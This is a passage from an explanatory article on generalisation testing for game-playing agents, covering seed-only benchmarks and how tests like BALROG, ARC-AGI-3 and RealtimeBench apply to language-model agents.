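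The policy trained on all four generators did best overall, but its training included every kind of map in the test. Its 91.5% therefore doesn't show how well it would perform on a new kind of map. Training on three generators and testing on the fourth, repeated so that each generator is held out once, would test this.

Like a new seed, a new generator changes many things at once. It can reveal that an agent has a habit that doesn't transfer, but the evaluator then needs to make a more specific change or examine the failures closely to identify the habit.

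### The case for seed-only benchmarks

A test of one factor covers only what the researcher thought to change. Changing the seed varies many factors at once, including in combinations that nobody would have chosen. Some factors matter only in combination, as the difficulty switch did in Freeway. Kirk and colleagues accept that procedural generation is often the only good way to create a large variety of layouts.

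Seed-only tests are also easy to set up, because the researcher only has to change a number. It is less clear that they save computing time. The full set of KAGE-Bench experiments took about 500 GPU-hours for one method, and ten runs of each Procgen game at the easy setting would take about 480. Researchers could reduce the KAGE-Bench figure by reusing agents, since all nine filter tests start from the same training setting.

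The strongest argument for random seeds is probably that, within a fixed protocol, they leave researchers less room to choose a convenient test. With 93 parameters, someone could try many changes and report only those that make a new method look good or an old one look bad. Kirk and colleagues warn that flexible benchmarks can lead researchers to compare methods under subtly different conditions that favour one of them.

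But the variety in a seed-only benchmark extends only to what its generator varies. CoinRun's generator can make a practically unlimited number of levels, and none has the coin in the middle. An evaluator can keep the advantages of seeds and still look for such habits:

1. Measure the average score on held-out seeds, using the benchmark's standard protocol.
2. List what all the training levels have in common, such as where the goal lies, what colour it is and what always happens just before a reward.
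3. Before testing any agent, choose a few of these regularities to break, one at a time.
4. For each change, work out what the suspected habit would score on its own, for example by running a fixed policy or hiding the goal.
5. Publish the results of every change, including those that had no effect.

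## Applying these tests to agents built on language models

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, so researchers knew which games and levels they had trained on. A language model has trained on an enormous collection of text, and often images, before it plays its first game, and usually only its developer knows what was in it.

### What the model may know before it plays

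Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN only on Freeway's default flavour, so they could be sure it had never encountered the others. Nobody outside the developer can be sure of this for a language model, because its training text may include a manual that describes the other flavours. Similarly, holding out the first level of Super Mario does not make the level new to a model whose training text includes walkthroughs of it.

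New seeds solve part of this problem, because no walkthrough can describe a level that a generator has only just produced. The rules, however, are the same on every seed. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoMem* that knowledge from pretraining transfers poorly to games that create a new world for each episode. This is true of maps but much less true of rules. One of the games they use is NetHack, and Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRO-LONG* that an agent probably knows its conventions.

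Prior knowledge can make a test more reasonable. A language model may recognise a dangerous NetHack monster by its name, which an agent trained from scratch could not do. The source of that knowledge won't matter to someone who only wants a capable player, but a researcher testing whether the model can learn a new game needs a game that can't have been in its training data.

Changing a rule can help separate recall from adaptation. For example, an evaluator could make lava safe and water deadly, and explain this in the instructions. A model that keeps avoiding lava and walking into water is probably relying on what it knew before. The evaluator should also test the same model with the usual rules, in case it is bad at following instructions.

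### BALROG and NetHack

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six games with generated levels into one test for language models. The games range from BabyAI, where the agent follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball", to the full game of NetHack. At each step the model receives a description of the situation, along with its recent observations and actions, and replies with an action in words. If the reply isn't a valid action, the software carries out a default one, such as moving north, and records the error.

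According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, models play each task between 5 and 25 times with different seeds. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each MiniHack episode counts as a success or a failure, while the score in the survival game Crafter is the percentage of milestones reached.

NetHack's in-game score doesn't reflect progress well, so BALROG scores an agent by how often people who reached the same dungeon level or experience level went on to win, as estimated from records of human games. An agent that scores 7% doesn't necessarily have a 7% chance of winning, because it could hurry down the stairs without becoming as strong as the people who usually get that far.

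In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best NetHack score, at 1.5%. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, even though when asked it correctly said that rotten food was dangerous.

Wu and colleagues list more recent results from the BALROG leaderboard, along with their own for Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model that can keep notes in files:

| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
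| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 55.0% | 27.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 27.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with files | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with files, after AutoMem | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.9% |

AutoMem uses a stronger language model to rewrite the instructions and code for keeping notes, and then to select good examples for training the smaller model to use memory. The resulting agent performs much better than the original Qwen agent, but its ranking against the leading models is uncertain. In MiniHack, it completed 12 of 40 episodes, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed the equivalent of 11. Each NetHack score came from only five episodes, and Gemini 3 Pro's score has a standard error of 3.2 points.

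Wu and colleagues kept a new version of the instructions and code only if it scored better on a fixed set of seeds, and they report final scores on seeds 42 to 51. If they used the same seeds for both, they tuned the agent on its test levels, and the final scores overestimate its performance on new levels.

Coding agents, which can write and run programs as they play, have gone much further in NetHack. Fox and colleagues gave such agents a complete log of the game to search. The best episode reached 25.7% in a single run, and 40.8% when the agent could play five episodes on one seed and keep its log between them. Both figures are for the best episode, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table. The agent that reached 40.8% could also use what it had recorded in earlier attempts at the same seed, so that figure isn't a zero-shot result on a new dungeon.

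All the models in the table predate the current generation, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Another way to limit the effect of prior knowledge is to invent new games and keep them private. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of turn-based games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 others for testing. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so skill at the public games helps less with them.

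The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, its score is $(h/a)^2$, up to a limit slightly above 100%. An agent that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* sets the limit at 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%. Fox and colleagues cap the squared value at 115%.)

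Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in spring 2026. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still managed only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, the best models had practically solved it, as the results published by ARC Prize show:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
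| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same private games. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Most of the points it lost in the standard harness therefore came from how it had to manage its memory, not from an inability to work out new games.

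With the second harness, it also needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it.

Private games prevent a model from recalling exact solutions, but its developer can still train it on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and suggests that it affected the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used coloured grid puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. Its training data had probably included many examples of the puzzles.

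There is no equally direct evidence for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model specifically for that format, but this doesn't show that it did. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its general ability to learn new games may therefore have improved less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

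Scores on the public games can't support a claim about generalisation, because the games are deterministic and the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on every one by replaying human moves. The Brute exploited the same weakness in Atari games.

### Training a language model on generated puzzles

Generated puzzles are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check each answer and give the reward. Reasoning Gym, a library released in 2025 for this purpose, provides many puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty and automatic checking.

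An evaluator can test a trained model on new seeds at the same difficulty, on harder settings, and on types of puzzle that were not in the training set. Each test measures a different kind of generalisation. A model might learn to solve small mazes from any seed but fail on large ones, or solve large mazes without getting any better at Sudoku.

With a pretrained model, each test also needs a score from before this training. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi_1$ the model after reinforcement learning. The improvement on a test set is

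$$J_{test}(\pi_1) - J_{test}(\pi_0)$$

Suppose the original model solves 30% of new mazes and 60% of Sudoku puzzles. After training only on mazes, it solves 80% of the mazes and still 60% of the Sudoku puzzles. Training has added 50 percentage points on mazes and nothing on Sudoku, but without the original model's scores, the 60% on Sudoku could be mistaken for successful transfer.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format. Counting invalid answers before and after training can reveal this.

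Fine-tuning on records of play raises the same problem. In *Orak*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller language models on games played by stronger ones. They report improvements in new situations within the training games, in games left out of the training, and in tasks such as mathematics and using websites. The models learned by imitation, with no reward for winning, so these results aren't evidence about reinforcement learning. Orak's 12 games are also famous, including Minecraft, Pokémon Red and 2048, so any game left out of the fine-tuning data was almost certainly in the pretraining data. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can still show what fine-tuning added.

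Evaluators can also change the task while keeping the rules. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language agents in NetHack and tests them zero-shot in MiniHack, where the cause of a failure is easier to see.

### When the game does not wait

BALROG, ARC-AGI-3 and Orak's standard evaluation all wait for the model's answer before advancing the game, even though Orak includes fast games such as Street Fighter III. The ALE waits too, but this matters less for a small network that chooses an action in milliseconds than for a language model that may take half a minute.

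*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, which tests language models on games that keep running while the model decides what to do. It includes six types of game, among them Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model receives a text description and chooses from the allowed actions. The previous control stays active until the model's answer takes effect, so Mario may run into an enemy while the model is still deciding whether to jump.

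They distinguish the time a model takes to answer from the age of its action. If the model observes the game at time $t^o$, answers at $t^r$, and its action takes effect at $t^a$, then

$$\text{response time} = t^r - t^o, \qquad \text{action age} = t^a - t^o$$

The action age can be longer because an answer may have to wait for the game's next step. This age determines how much the situation has changed by the time the action takes effect.

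Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds per answer on average, with Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions and took about half a second. The table averages the scores over the six games, where 100 means reaching a fixed target in each:

| Game speed | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
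| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol won five of the six games when the games paused, but Jev did far better overall when they ran live, without pausing. Answering quickly wasn't enough to do well, since the ten models that averaged under a second had live scores ranging from 1.7 to 16.6.

As with sticky actions, the old control continues until a new one takes over. But a 19-second delay lasts about 1,140 Atari frames, while sticky actions at the usual setting delay a new action by a third of a frame on average. Even Jev's delay is about three times that of the robot in Physical Atari. A language model that plays well with sticky actions when the game pauses for each response may therefore be useless when the game keeps running.

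A slow model can still help a fast one between games. In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol examined Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Each game had ten tasks for learning, ten for choosing between versions of the instructions and ten for the final test. The chosen instructions raised Jev's average by 13.4 points on the tasks used to choose them, but by 10.7 points on the test tasks, from 13.5 to 24.2. Reporting the first figure would have exaggerated the benefit. The test covered new tasks in the same six games, so it doesn't show that the instructions would help in a new game.

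RealtimeBench also needs a baseline score from an agent that never answers. In live Snake, five of the 13 models scored exactly 0.12, which corresponds to one piece of food in ten games. A snake with no useful control would probably collect about as much, and the baseline would test this.

### What to keep and what to replace

| Earlier practice | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Testing on new seeds | Keep it, but draw the seeds after the model's training has ended |
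| Holding out a game mode or famous level | Use a private game or changed rules instead |
| Turning on sticky actions | Keep it for games where a published list of moves could work, and add a live clock if timing matters |
| Measuring random play | Keep it, and add the model's score before any training on the task |
| Comparing training and test levels | Do this only for training whose levels are known |
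| Reporting frame skip and available actions | Also report the harness, reasoning setting, length of history and limit on actions |

Repeated training runs are the hardest part of these tests to apply to language models, because a researcher who can train DQN ten times can't ask a company to do the same with its largest model. The standard errors on the BALROG leaderboard therefore reflect only differences between episodes. They can help show that one particular model plays better than another, but not that its training method is better.

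Repeating the test can be expensive. One evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and the reasoning setting. An evaluator with a limited budget can use fewer steps per episode or a cheaper reasoning setting, but should make the same change for every model.
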